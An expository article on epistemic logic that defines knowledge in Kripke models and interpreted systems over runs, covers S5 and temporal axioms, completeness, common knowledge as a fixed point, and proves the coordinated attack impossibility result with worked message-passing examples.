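# Knowledge in interpreted systems: semantics over runs and completeness by canonical models

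## Possible worlds, time and proof

Epistemic logic studies what follows from someone knowing something, and what one agent can know about another's knowledge. Computer scientists use interpreted systems to model knowledge that changes over time, as when people exchange letters or processors exchange messages. An interpreted system describes a group of agents by all their possible joint histories. An agent knows a fact when the fact holds at every moment that the agent cannot tell apart from the present one.

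*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which Ann e-mails Bob on a Monday that they will meet for dinner on the first Sunday of August, and Bob reads the message that evening. Both then know about the dinner, and Bob knows that Ann knows because she told him. But Ann does not know that Bob knows, because she cannot tell whether he has read the message. If Bob replies on Tuesday morning and Ann reads the reply that evening, she then knows that Bob knows that she knows. Bob does not know that she knows this, because he cannot tell whether she has read his reply. Each further e-mail, once read, adds another level of knowledge but leaves its sender unsure whether it was read.

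Engineers reason about machines in the same way. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, cite the usual argument that when the acknowledgement arrives, the sender "knows that the current packet has been delivered" and can discard its copy. They found it ironic that formal proofs about such protocols did not mention knowledge and obscured the intuition with combinatorics. Proofs that use the word "knows" need an exact definition of it.

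### Knowing as ruling out

To know φ means that φ holds in every situation one cannot rule out. This meaning goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Hintikka was the first to spell it out. He held to it for decades. Rendsvig and Symons (2019), in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, quote a passage from 2007 in which knowledge amounts to a "dichotomy of the space of all possible scenarios" into those compatible with what one knows and the rest.

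The mathematical form now in use is due to Saul Kripke. A Kripke model for agents 1, …, m consists of

- a non-empty set of states, also called possible worlds;
- a rule π that fixes which basic facts p, q, … are true at each state;
- for each agent i, a relation ∼i between states, where s ∼i t means that i has the same information at s as at t.

Each ∼i must be an equivalence relation, meaning that every state is related to itself (reflexivity), if s ∼i t then t ∼i s (symmetry), and if s ∼i t and t ∼i u then s ∼i u (transitivity). Truth is defined for the smallest formulas first, then for those built from them. A basic fact is true at s if π makes it true there, ¬φ is true at s if φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at s if both φ and ψ are. **K_i φ is true at s exactly when φ is true at every state t with s ∼i t.** The other connectives are abbreviations. For instance, φ ⇒ ψ stands for ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

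A model with three states describes Monday evening. Let p be the fact that dinner is on Sunday. At state r, p is true and Bob has read the message. At u, p is true and the message is still unread. At x, p is false and Ann has sent nothing. Ann cannot tell r from u, and Bob cannot tell u from x, but each can distinguish every other pair of states. At r both of them know p. But Ann considers u possible, and at u Bob does not know p because he considers x possible. So K_b p ∧ ¬K_a K_b p is true at r, as intended.

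Two features of this model carry over to everything later. First, states r and u agree on the only basic fact in the language but differ in what Bob knows, so a list of true basic facts does not identify a state. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) make the same point in *Reasoning About Knowledge* with a model of the same shape. Second, the model needs x even though both agents have ruled it out at r. Without x, Bob would know p at u as well, so Ann would know at r that he knows p.

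To explain the choice of equivalence relations, Fagin and colleagues use an example in which two players each take one card from a deck of three. A player cannot tell two deals apart exactly when she holds the same card in both, so this relation between deals is automatically reflexive, symmetric and transitive. The same holds whenever an agent's information determines what it can rule out. In an interpreted system, the agent's local state, which is all the information it has at a given moment, plays the role of the card.

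### The axioms for knowledge

The axiom system S5 proves exactly the formulas that are true at every state of every such model. In the numbering used by Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, S5 has five axioms and two rules, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas and i for any agent.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | all tautologies of propositional logic | whatever is true by the meaning of "not" and "and" alone, such as K_i p ∨ ¬K_i p |
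| K2 | K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ K_i ψ | an agent knows what follows from what it knows |
| K3 | K_i φ ⇒ φ | an agent knows only truths |
| K4 | K_i φ ⇒ K_i K_i φ | an agent that knows something knows that it does |
| K5 | ¬K_i φ ⇒ K_i ¬K_i φ | an agent that does not know something knows that it does not |
| R1 | from φ and φ ⇒ ψ infer ψ | modus ponens |
| R2 | from φ infer K_i φ | every agent knows whatever the system proves |

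K2 and R2 hold in Kripke models whatever the relations are like. The other three knowledge axioms hold because each ∼i is an equivalence relation. K3 follows from reflexivity, K4 from transitivity, and K5 from symmetry and transitivity together. For example, to prove K5, suppose i does not know φ at s. Then φ fails at some u with s ∼i u. Take any t with s ∼i t. By symmetry t ∼i s, so by transitivity t ∼i u, and i does not know φ at t either. Since t was arbitrary, i knows at s that it does not know φ.

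R2 applies only to formulas that already have a proof, so it does not give φ ⇒ K_i φ, which would mean that every agent knows every truth. A proof is a list of formulas, each an instance of an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. For example, we can prove K_i(p ∧ q) ⇒ K_i p by starting with the tautology (p ∧ q) ⇒ p, applying R2 to get K_i((p ∧ q) ⇒ p), and then using K2 to distribute K_i over the implication.

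K4 follows from the rest of the list. K3 yields K_i φ ⇒ ¬K_i ¬K_i φ (if i knows φ, it cannot know that it does not). K5 yields ¬K_i ¬K_i φ ⇒ K_i ¬K_i ¬K_i φ. The contrapositive of K5 is ¬K_i ¬K_i φ ⇒ K_i φ, from which R2 and K2 give K_i ¬K_i ¬K_i φ ⇒ K_i K_i φ. Chaining the first, second and last of these implications gives K4. Authors tend to keep K4 anyway because it expresses a principle people want to argue about.

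Philosophers dispute these axioms, K5 most of all. A real person's possibility relation need not be an equivalence relation. Fagin and colleagues imagine a father, Fred, who refuses to consider that his son takes drugs, although nothing he has seen rules it out. If the son does take them, the actual world is not among those Fred considers possible, so reflexivity fails, and K3 fails with it. Many philosophers would say that Fred believes, but does not know, that his son doesn't take drugs. K2 and R2 are harder to avoid because they follow from the possible-worlds approach itself. Together they imply that every agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows.

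Fagin and colleagues answer that no single notion of knowledge is right for every purpose. In their systems the designer ascribes knowledge from outside, and "i knows φ" means that φ follows from i's information, whether or not i could ever work it out. They ascribe knowledge in this sense even to a wire. Knowledge that an agent can report when asked is a different notion, and they concede that an agent that has to act on what it knows must also be able to compute it. The external notion seems right for proving things about protocols, and it is the one the S5 axioms describe.

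### Adding time

Linear-time logic adds two operators for describing change over a history that proceeds in steps 0, 1, 2, and so on. The formula ○φ ("next φ") is true at a moment if φ is true one step later. The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ is true now or at some later moment and φ is true at every moment from now up to that one. Two abbreviations are common. ◇φ ("eventually φ") is short for true U φ, and □φ ("always φ") is short for ¬◇¬φ. Both include the present moment. If the reply is going to reach Ann, the formula K_b p ∧ ¬K_a K_b p ∧ ◇K_a K_b p is true on Monday evening.

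The axioms and rules for time, to which one adds K1 and R1, are these.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | ○φ ∧ ○(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ ○ψ | what holds next is closed under inference |
| T2 | ○¬φ ⇔ ¬○φ | φ fails next exactly when it is not the case that φ holds next |
| T3 | φ U ψ ⇔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ U ψ)) | "until" holds if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "until" still holds next |
| RT1 | from φ infer ○φ | whatever the system proves also holds next |
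| RT2 | from φ′ ⇒ ¬ψ ∧ ○φ′ infer φ′ ⇒ ¬(φ U ψ) | if φ′ excludes ψ and always renews itself, then ψ never comes, and "φ until ψ" is false |

Van der Meyden states T2 as an equivalence in *Properties of Knowledge and Time*, and both directions matter. The left-to-right direction guarantees that there is a next moment, and the right-to-left direction guarantees that there is only one. If time could branch at the next step, and ○φ meant that φ holds on every branch, p might hold on one branch and fail on another, so neither ○p nor ○¬p would be true.

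Without RT2, T3 does not fix the meaning of "until". T3 only unwinds "until" one step at a time, so it also holds on a weaker reading, on which φ U ψ is also true when φ holds forever and ψ never does. RT2 rules out that reading. It is a form of induction, the principle that a condition always holds if it holds now and carries over from each moment to the next.

Halpern and colleagues call the system made up of both lists S5^U_m, where m is the number of agents. None of its axioms relates K_i to ○ or U. Such axioms appear only with assumptions about what agents remember and whether they know the time.

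### What a completeness proof has to do

Definitions that connect truth in models with provability from axioms recur throughout the subject. Each is stated for a given class of models and axiom system.

- A formula is **valid** if it is true at every state of every model in the class, and **satisfiable** if it is true at some state of some model in the class.
- A formula is **consistent** if the system does not prove its negation.
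- The system is **sound** if every formula it proves is valid, and **complete** if it proves every valid formula.

Whether a formula is valid depends on the class of models. Restricting the class may make more formulas valid, since it leaves fewer possible counterexamples. K3 is valid over models with equivalence relations but not over models in general, as the example of Fred shows. This is why a restriction on agents, such as giving them all a clock, can require a new axiom.

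Soundness is usually easier to prove than completeness. It requires checking that each axiom is valid and that each rule preserves validity. A sound system cannot refute a formula that is true at some state of a model, so any such formula is consistent. For example, K_b p ∧ ¬K_a K_b p is true at a state of the three-state model, so S5 cannot refute it.

Completeness is harder to prove because it requires a proof of every valid formula. Logicians therefore use an equivalent condition. *A system that contains K1 and R1 is complete exactly when every consistent formula is satisfiable.* Suppose every consistent formula is satisfiable, and let φ be valid. If the system did not prove φ, it would not prove ¬¬φ either, so ¬φ would be consistent. Then ¬φ would be true at some state, which contradicts the validity of φ. Conversely, suppose the system is complete and φ is consistent. The system does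 not prove ¬φ, so ¬φ is not valid, and φ is true at some state.

To prove completeness, it is enough to show that every formula the axioms do not refute is true in some model. The standard method builds this model from maximal consistent sets of formulas, which are consistent sets that become inconsistent if any other formula is added. For knowledge alone the construction is short. Adding time makes it considerably harder, because the model must consist of runs in which every "eventually" is fulfilled after finitely many steps.

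### Where the runs came from

Halpern and colleagues credit Sato (1977) with the first propositional logic of knowledge and time, in *A Study of Kripke-type Models for Some Modal Logics*, a proof theory paper from Kyoto. The paper also treats the puzzle of the unfaithful wives, which involves time as well as knowledge. The link with computing came in 1984, when Halpern and Moses presented the first version of their paper at a conference on distributed computing and Daniel Lehmann published related work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the interpretation of knowledge as indistinguishability back at least to Lehmann. Several more logics of knowledge and time followed in the next few years. They often used the same notation with different meanings, which made their results hard to compare.

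The 1995 book by Fagin and colleagues, including Moses and Moshe Vardi, gave the field a common framework. Its basic object is the run, one complete possible history of a system. The states of its Kripke models are points, each consisting of a run and a time.

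## How formulas get truth values along the runs of a system

Reading a set of histories as a Kripke model requires specifying which moments an agent can tell apart. An interpreted system does this by giving each agent a **local state**, all the information the agent has at a given moment. For a processor, this might be the values of its variables and the messages it has received. For a poker player, Fagin and colleagues propose the player's own cards, the bets so far and anything the player has learned about the others' habits, and they ask whether to include an unhappy childhood. The definition leaves such choices to the modeler.

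Some relevant facts are not available to any agent, such as that a message is in transit or that a line is down. The state of the **environment** includes these facts. With m agents, a **global state** is a tuple (l_e, l_1, …, l_m), where l_e is the state of the environment and l_i is the local state of agent i. The division between agents and environment is a matter of convenience. For example, a message buffer can be an agent or part of the environment.

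A **run** r is a function from the times 0, 1, 2, … to global states, so r(n) is the global state at time n. The times are ticks of a clock outside the system, and an agent need not have access to it. One tick can stand for a microsecond or for one bet in a poker game. If a process halts, its run repeats the last global state forever.

A **point** is a pair (r, n) of a run and a time, and r_i(n) is agent i's local state at that point. A **system** is a non-empty set ℛ of runs. An **interpreted system** ℐ = (ℛ, π) consists of a system ℛ and a rule π that determines which basic facts are true at each point. Two points are **indistinguishable** to agent i, written (r, n) ∼_i (r′, n′), when r_i(n) = r′_i(n′). Such points may differ in run, time, or both.

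### Truth at a point

The notation (ℐ, r, n) ⊨ φ means that φ is true at the point (r, n) of ℐ. The definition again proceeds from smaller formulas to larger ones:

- (ℐ, r, n) ⊨ p, for a basic fact p, if π makes p true at (r, n);
- (ℐ, r, n) ⊨ ¬φ if φ is not true at (r, n);
- (ℐ, r, n) ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if both φ and ψ are true at (r, n);
- (ℐ, r, n) ⊨ K_i φ if (ℐ, r′, n′) ⊨ φ for every point (r′, n′) of ℐ with (r, n) ∼i (r′, n′);
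- (ℐ, r, n) ⊨ ○φ if (ℐ, r, n+1) ⊨ φ;
- (ℐ, r, n) ⊨ φ U ψ if there is a time n′ ≥ n with (ℐ, r, n′) ⊨ ψ, and (ℐ, r, n″) ⊨ φ for every n″ with n ≤ n″ < n′.

Each "if" here means "if and only if". ◇ and □ abbreviate formulas that use U, as before. A formula is valid in ℐ when it is true at every point of ℐ.

The clauses for time involve only the run r, while the clause for K_i ranges over all runs of the system. So the truth value of a formula without K_i depends only on the run and on π. Whether an agent knows something also depends on which other runs the system contains, so adding a run can make a true formula K_i φ false.

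### Six runs

Suppose a sender S holds a bit and sends it to a receiver R at time 0. The message arrives at time 1 or never. If it arrives, R immediately sends an acknowledgement, which arrives at time 2 or never. Both agents have a clock.

For each bit there are three possible runs. In run L the message is lost, in run A the message arrives but the acknowledgement is lost, and in run D both arrive. A subscript gives the bit, so D₀ is the run in which S holds 0 and both arrive. S's local state consists of the time, the bit and, once it arrives, the acknowledgement. R's local state consists of the time and the bit, with a dash in place of the bit until R receives the message. The environment is always in the same state.

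| Run | S at 0 | R at 0 | S at 1 | R at 1 | S at 2 | R at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ | (0, 0) | (0, –) | (1, 0) | (1, –) | (2, 0) | (2, –) |
| A₀ | (0, 0) | (0, –) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| D₀ | (0, 0) | (0, –) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0, ack) | (2, 0) |
| L₁ | (0, 1) | (0, –) | (1, 1) | (1, –) | (2, 1) | (2, –) |
| A₁ | (0, 1) | (0, –) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
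| D₁ | (0, 1) | (0, –) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1, ack) | (2, 1) |

After time 2, only the clock readings change. Let p be the fact that the bit is 0, and q the fact that S has received the acknowledgement. At the point (D₀, 2), both messages have arrived.

*R knows the bit.* R's local state is (2, 0), which it has at only one other point, (A₀, 2). The bit is 0 at both points, so K_R p is true.

*S knows that R knows the bit.* At (D₀, 2), S's local state is (2, 0, ack), which occurs at no other point. K_R p is true at (D₀, 2), so K_S K_R p is true there too.

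*R does not know that S knows this.* At (D₀, 2), R cannot rule out (A₀, 2). S has the same local state, (2, 0), at (A₀, 2) and (L₀, 2). At (L₀, 2), R has received nothing and cannot rule out (L₁, 2), where the bit is 1. So K_R p is false at (L₀, 2), K_S K_R p is false at (A₀, 2), and K_R K_S K_R p is false at (D₀, 2).

The last argument uses a chain of points, D₀ ∼R A₀ ∼S L₀ ∼R L₁, all at time 2. Each link corresponds to one of the three operators in K_R K_S K_R p, and p is false at L₁. At D₀, p would be common knowledge only if no chain from D₀, of any length, ended at a point where p is false.

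Formulas with time operators are evaluated the same way. The formula ◇K_S K_R p is true at (D₀, 0) because K_S K_R p becomes true at time 2. It is false at (L₀, 0), although the two points have the same global state. The formula ¬q U K_R p means that R learns the bit and that no acknowledgement reaches S before then. It is true at time 0 in D₀ and A₀ but false in L₀, where R never learns the bit. S has the same local state at the start of all three runs, so at time 0 S does not know that R will ever know the bit.

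With a clock, S can learn from the absence of an acknowledgement. If none has come by time 2, S knows that none ever will, so K_S □¬q is true at (A₀, 2). If we delete the clock reading from S's local state, that state is 0 at both (A₀, 2) and (D₀, 0). At (D₀, 0) an acknowledgement is still to come, so K_S □¬q is now false at (A₀, 2). According to van der Meyden's *Semantics for Knowledge and Time*, a process that receives a message in an asynchronous system, where any step may take any amount of time, learns that the other process sent it, but not how long ago or what time it is now.

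R can also learn from not receiving a message. At (L₀, 1) R knows that the channel has lost a message, because S sends one at time 0 in all six runs. Suppose we add two runs, one for each bit, in which S sends nothing. R then has local state (1, –) in the new runs as well, so at (L₀, 1) it no longer knows that S sent a message. Every agent knows, at every point, whatever holds in every run, such as the rules of a protocol.

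The three results at (D₀, 2) do not depend on the clocks or on S sending the bit only once. Fagin and colleagues study a version without clocks in which S repeats the bit in every round until an acknowledgement arrives, and R repeats the acknowledgement forever once it has the bit. Their local states omit how often S has sent the bit, although they could have included it. Sergot's *‘Interpreted Systems’ and Epistemic Logic* (2008) reduces this version to six global states, which correspond to the six rows of the table at time 2 with the clock readings removed. In this version too, K_S K_R p is true once the acknowledgement has arrived, and K_R K_S K_R p is false.

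### From systems to Kripke models and back

Every interpreted system yields a Kripke model whose states are the points of the system. Each ∼_i is an equivalence relation because it relates two points exactly when agent i has the same local state at both. The truth clause for K_i is the same as in Kripke models, so a formula built from basic facts with ¬, ∧ and K_i has the same truth value at (r, n) in the system as in the model. All the S5 axioms are therefore valid in every interpreted system.

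In the other direction, every Kripke model with equivalence relations comes from an interpreted system in which nothing ever changes. Take such a model. For a state s, let [s]_i be the set of all states that agent i cannot tell apart from s, which is the equivalence class of s. Now define a run r_s for each state s by

r_s(n) = (s, [s]_1, …, [s]_m) for every time n.

In run r_s, the environment is always in state s, and agent i's local state is always the equivalence class [s]_i. We define a basic fact to be true at (r_s, n) exactly when it is true at s in the model. The classes [s]_i and [t]_i are equal exactly when s ∼i t, so agent i has the same local state in r_s and r_t exactly when it cannot tell s from t.

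It remains to check that a formula φ without time operators is true at (r_s, n) exactly when it is true at s. For basic facts this holds by definition, and ¬ and ∧ preserve it. For K_i φ, suppose that φ has the property. K_i φ is true at (r_s, n) exactly when φ is true at all points (r_t, n′) with s ∼i t. By the supposition, φ is true at (r_t, n′) exactly when it is true at t, whatever n′ is. So K_i φ is true at (r_s, n) exactly when φ is true at every state t with s ∼i t, which is the condition for K_i φ to be true at s.

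The three-state model of Ann and Bob becomes three constant runs. In the first, Bob has read the message; in the second, it lies unread; in the third, Ann has sent nothing. Ann has the same local state in the first two runs and a different one in the third. Bob has one local state in the first run and another in the last two. In some other models, two states differ in their basic facts although each agent has the same local state at both. These models need the environment's component, because without it the two runs would be identical.

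Game theorists often start from the equivalence classes. Fagin and colleagues explain that in the structures Robert Aumann introduced in 1976, each agent has a partition of the states into "information sets", and an agent knows an event at a state when the event contains the information set that includes that state. Each partition corresponds to exactly one equivalence relation, so this is the same notion of knowledge, defined without formulas.

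Together, the two translations show that a formula without time operators is satisfiable in an interpreted system exactly when it is satisfiable in a Kripke model with equivalence relations. Since S5 is sound and complete for those Kripke models, it is also sound and complete for interpreted systems in the language without time operators. Constant runs are not enough for a language with time operators, because φ ⇔ ○φ holds in them for every formula φ, so they cannot satisfy even p ∧ ○¬p.

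The match also requires that we admit every set of runs. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) describes a state of knowledge that S5 allows but that some natural kinds of system rule out. Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows that if p is true, Bob knows it, and if p is false, Bob does not know that it is false. Suppose p fully describes the relevant part of the world, Alice and Bob observed that part independently, neither ever forgets anything, and the world has no effect on their later communication. If p were false at a point Alice considers possible, Bob could honestly tell her there "I don't know p", and she would conclude that p is false. But neither of them had ruled out p alone, and when observations are independent in this way, two people who cannot rule out p separately cannot do it by talking either. So p is true at every point Alice considers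 possible, which means she knows p, contradicting the description.

The same state is easy to reach if p is the fact that the line between Alice and Bob is up. Alice says hello, and Bob hears her. Alice cannot tell whether he did, but she knows that if the line is up, Bob heard her and so knows that it is up. If the line is down, Bob hears nothing and cannot tell whether the line is down or Alice said nothing. Here p affects which messages get through. Fagin and colleagues proved that the three assumptions (no forgetting, independent initial observations, no influence of the world on what happens next) together require an axiom beyond S5, and that S5 is complete again if any one of them is dropped.

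### Basic facts at points or at global states

Halpern and colleagues let π assign truth values at points, as above. In their 1995 book, Fagin and colleagues let π assign them at global states, so a basic fact must have the same truth value at any two points with the same global state. In the six runs, "the acknowledgement will arrive" could be a basic fact only under the first convention, since it is true at (D₀, 0) and false at (L₀, 0), which have the same global state. Fagin and colleagues prefer to express it with a time operator, as ◇q. Under their convention, any two points with the same global state agree on all formulas without time operators, which seems reasonable if the global state is meant to include everything relevant.

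Assigning truth values to global states rather than to points makes no difference to which axioms are sound and complete. It gives a smaller class of systems, so every axiom that is valid in the larger class remains valid. Completeness also requires every consistent formula to be true at some point of a system in the smaller class. Adding the pair (r, n) to the environment's state at each point (r, n) converts any system in the larger class into one in the smaller class. No two points then have the same global state, so any assignment of truth values to points is also one to global states. The relations ∼i don't change because the environment is not one of the agents, so every formula keeps its truth value. The conversion conflicts only with a requirement that all runs start from the same global state, and only at time 0. Halpern and colleagues note that their completeness proofs already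 build systems in which different points have different global states, or can easily be changed to do so.

### Grounded semantics

Interpreted systems and Kripke models validate the same formulas about knowledge alone. Sergot justifies the extra structure of interpreted systems with a complaint that people who build computer systems often make about modal logic. They object that nothing connects the states and relations of a Kripke model to the states of an actual machine, and that outside the logic of time it is hard to say what the relations stand for. An engineer then learns very little from a completeness theorem about such models. A semantics is **computationally grounded** if it evaluates formulas on a structure that directly represents the system. Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, trace the demand for such a semantics in work on multi-agent systems to a suggestion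 that Wooldridge made in 2000.

If we had described the six-run example with a bare Kripke model, we would have had to decide which situations S and R consider possible, and a mistake there would have affected the conclusions. With runs, we wrote down what the channel can do and what each agent records, and the relations followed from that. When we deleted S's clock reading, ∼S changed accordingly.

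Grounding does not make a model correct, however. Someone still has to choose the local states, and Fagin and colleagues call finding a good representation "far more of an art than a science". They also point out that π is not part of the system itself, since outside observers add it to help their analysis. As the constant runs show, one can always construct artificial local states for a Kripke model. Grounding is useful when the local states are those of an actual or planned machine.

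### Knowledge ascribed from outside

*What Can Machines Know?* contrasts two ways AI researchers had ascribed knowledge to machines. In the classical approach, a machine knows what its data structures express, for example the formulas in its memory. In the situated-automata approach, a machine knows whatever its current state carries information about. Interpreted systems take the second approach, in which the designer ascribes knowledge from outside and the machine need not be able to report it.

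This is why the S5 axioms are uncontroversial here, although philosophers dispute them for people. If a fact is true and depends only on agent i's local state, then i knows it, because it is true at every point where i has that local state. Whether i knows φ depends only on i's local state. So if i knows φ, it knows that it does (K4), and if i does not know φ, it knows that it does not (K5). The agent does not have to reflect on anything. At (D₀, 2), R knows that it does not know whether S received the acknowledgement, even if R is a circuit that only stores a bit and sends a reply.

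Fagin and colleagues use a model of a knowledge base, a program that someone tells facts and then questions, to show how far this knowledge can go beyond computation. The program's local state is the list of facts it has been told. These facts are all true, contain no knowledge operators, and concern a world that does not change. The system has a run for every possible state of the world and every order in which someone might tell the program true facts about it. The program knows a statement ψ about the world exactly when ψ follows logically from the facts on its list. If ψ follows, it is true at every point where the program has the same list, because everything on the list is true there. If ψ does not follow, everything on the list is true and ψ is false in some possible state of the world, and the program has the same list at some point in a run with that state. So the program knows ψ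 as soon as the facts imply it, even if working out the implication would take a very long time.

The result depends on having all of those runs. Suppose that p, if true, is always the first thing the program is told. The system then excludes the runs that break this rule, so a program that is told q first knows that p is false, even though q does not imply not-p.

An agent that knows everything its information implies is logically omniscient. This is a serious defect if the aim is to describe reasoning, but it suits some other purposes. Sergot mentions cryptography, where the question is often whether an eavesdropper has enough information in principle to decode a message. But most public-key encryption relies on the amount of computation an eavesdropper would need. The public key and the encrypted text together usually determine the message, so by this definition an eavesdropper who has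 both already knows it.

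## Common knowledge over runs

In the six-run example, S can come to know that R knows the bit, but R never knows that S knows this. Such a gap can matter at any depth of nesting. Fagin and colleagues give the example of the rule that red means stop. Even if every driver knows the rule, a driver at a green light has to allow for someone running the red unless she also knows that the others know the rule and follow it. The philosopher David Lewis, who first studied common knowledge in 1969, held that a convention must be common knowledge among the people who share it.

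The formula Eφ ("everyone knows φ") is true when each of the m agents knows φ. E²φ is EEφ, and in general E^(k+1)φ is E applied to E^kφ. The formula Cφ ("φ is **common knowledge**") is true at a point if E^kφ is true there for every k ≥ 1.

Sometimes a finite number of levels is enough. In the muddy children puzzle, k children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead except its own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows whether it is muddy, and they answer simultaneously. They all say "no" to the first k − 1 questions, and then the muddy ones say "yes". If k > 1, every child already knew what the father announced. But suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Before the announcement, Alice considers it possible that Bob sees no mud at all. Afterwards, Bob's first "no" shows her that he does see some,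 and it must be hers. Halpern and Moses explain that, in general, the muddy children need E^k of the father's fact to find out that they are muddy, and before he speaks they have only E^(k−1).

### Chains of indistinguishable points

A point is **reachable** from (r, n) if a finite chain of steps leads to it, where each step joins two points that some agent cannot tell apart. Different steps may involve different agents. **Cφ is true at a point exactly when φ is true at every point reachable from it.**

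To prove this, we show by induction that E^kφ is true at a point exactly when φ is true at every point k steps away. For k = 1, this is the truth clause for K_i applied to each agent. Suppose it holds for k. E^(k+1)φ is true at a point exactly when E^kφ is true at every point one step away, which by hypothesis means that φ is true at every point k + 1 steps away. Cφ is true at a point exactly when E^kφ is true there for all k ≥ 1, so exactly when φ is true at every reachable point. The starting point is itself reachable, because no agent can distinguish it from itself.

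Reachability is an equivalence relation, so C satisfies the same S5 axioms as K_i, and Cφ has the same truth value at both ends of any chain.

In the six-run example, the chain from D₀ to L₁ extends to all the points at time 2:

D₀ ∼R A₀ ∼S L₀ ∼R L₁ ∼S A₁ ∼R D₁.

The bit is 0 in the first three runs and 1 in the others, so its value is not common knowledge at time 2 in any of them. The six points at time 0 are also connected, as are those at time 1, and only the clock readings change after time 2, so the bit's value never becomes common knowledge. The facts that are common knowledge at time n are those that hold at time n in all six runs, such as the time itself and the fact that S sent its bit at time 0.

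At time 2, L₀ is one step along the chain from a point where the bit is 1, A₀ is two steps away and D₀ is three. If p is "the bit is 0", then Ep is false at L₀, Ep is true but E²p is false at A₀, and E²p is true but E³p is false at D₀. Each message that arrives adds one level of E. Further acknowledgements would lengthen the chain, but it would still lead to a point where the bit is 1.

### Common knowledge as a fixed point

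Halpern and colleagues use two axioms and a rule for E and C.

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Eφ ⇔ K_1 φ ∧ … ∧ K_m φ | everyone knows φ exactly when each agent does |
| C2 | Cφ ⇒ E(φ ∧ Cφ) | if φ is common knowledge, everyone knows φ and knows that it is common knowledge |
| RC1 | from φ ⇒ E(ψ ∧ φ) infer φ ⇒ Cψ | if φ never holds without everyone knowing both ψ and φ, then ψ is common knowledge whenever φ holds |

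RC1 is sound because its premise applies at every step of a chain. If φ is true at a point, then ψ and φ are true at every point one step away. Since φ is true there, ψ and φ are true at every point two steps away, and so on.

The converse of C2 follows from K3, since anyone who knows that Cφ is true is right. So Cφ is a solution for X of the equation

X ⇔ E(φ ∧ X).

The equation X ⇔ E(φ ∧ X) has solutions other than Cφ. The formula *false* is one, because nobody knows a falsehood, and so is C(φ ∧ ψ) for any ψ. But any solution X satisfies X ⇒ E(φ ∧ X), so RC1 yields X ⇒ Cφ. Cφ is therefore the weakest solution, true wherever any other solution is, and is called the **greatest fixed point**. (RT2, by contrast, makes φ U ψ the strongest solution of T3.) Halpern and Moses think the fixed-point description is closer to how common knowledge arises. The muddy children enter a situation in which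 every child knows the father's fact and knows that they are all in this situation, rather than learning infinitely many facts one by one.

Halpern and colleagues prove that S5^U_m with C1, C2 and RC1 is sound and complete for the class of all interpreted systems. However, adding C breaks compactness, since a set of formulas can be unsatisfiable even when all its finite subsets are satisfiable, and it makes validity computationally harder to decide.

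### The coordinated attack problem

Jim Gray described the following problem in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If they attack together they win, and if one attacks alone he loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Tonight the messenger happens to get through every time. How long do the generals need to arrange an attack?

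The two generals never manage to coordinate an attack. Neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. But as with Ann and Bob's e-mails, no matter how many messages and acknowledgements they exchange, the sender of the last one is unsure whether it arrived. Halpern and Moses formalized this regress as a theorem about common knowledge. In their model, each general follows a deterministic protocol, so his local state determines which messages he sends and whether he attacks. Under a correct protocol, neither general ever attacks alone, and neither attacks if no message ever arrives.

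Let ψ be the fact that both generals are attacking, and suppose that ψ holds at some point under a correct protocol. At every point that A cannot tell apart from this one, A has the same local state and so attacks, and since the protocol is correct, B attacks too. So A knows ψ, and by the same reasoning so does B. Hence ψ ⇒ Eψ is valid, and RC1 gives ψ ⇒ Cψ. The generals can therefore attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

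Halpern and Moses make two assumptions about the messenger:

- at any time, it is possible that no message will arrive from then on;
- an agent that receives nothing for a while considers it possible that nobody else received anything in that time either.

In this model, each agent's local state is its complete history, meaning its initial state, the messages it has sent and received, and its clock readings if it has a clock. Coarser local states would only add indistinguishability links between points.

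**Theorem.** Let r be a run, and let r⁻ be a run that has the same initial states and clock readings as r and in which no message arrives before time n. Then the same facts are common knowledge at (r, n) and at (r⁻, n).

It is enough to find a chain between the two points. The proof is by induction on d, the number of messages that arrive in r before time n. If d = 0, every agent has the same local state at both points, so one step suffices. If d > 0, let t be the time when the last of these messages arrives, let j be an agent that receives a message at t, and let i be any other agent. Since i receives nothing after t, there is a run r′ in which i has the same local states as in r up to time n, but only i receives messages from t on. So (r, n) ∼i (r′, n). Fewer than d messages arrive in r′ before time n, so by the induction hypothesis a chain leads from (r′, n) to (r⁻, n), and the step from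 (r, n) to (r′, n) completes it. In the six-run example the chain is D₀ ∼R A₀ ∼S L₀, where the first step removes the acknowledgement and the second removes the message.

If no message arrives, the generals do not attack, so Cψ is false. By the theorem, Cψ is then false in every other run too, so under any correct protocol nobody ever attacks. If enough messages get through, the generals can reach E^kψ′ for many facts ψ′ and any k, but no finite k is enough. If messages are likely enough to arrive, the generals can attack with a high probability of success.

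The theorem allows a fact to become common knowledge if it would also have done so without any messages. For example, if both generals can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. The proof does not use the assumption that messages may stop for good, so the theorem also holds for channels that deliver every message eventually, with no limit on the delay.

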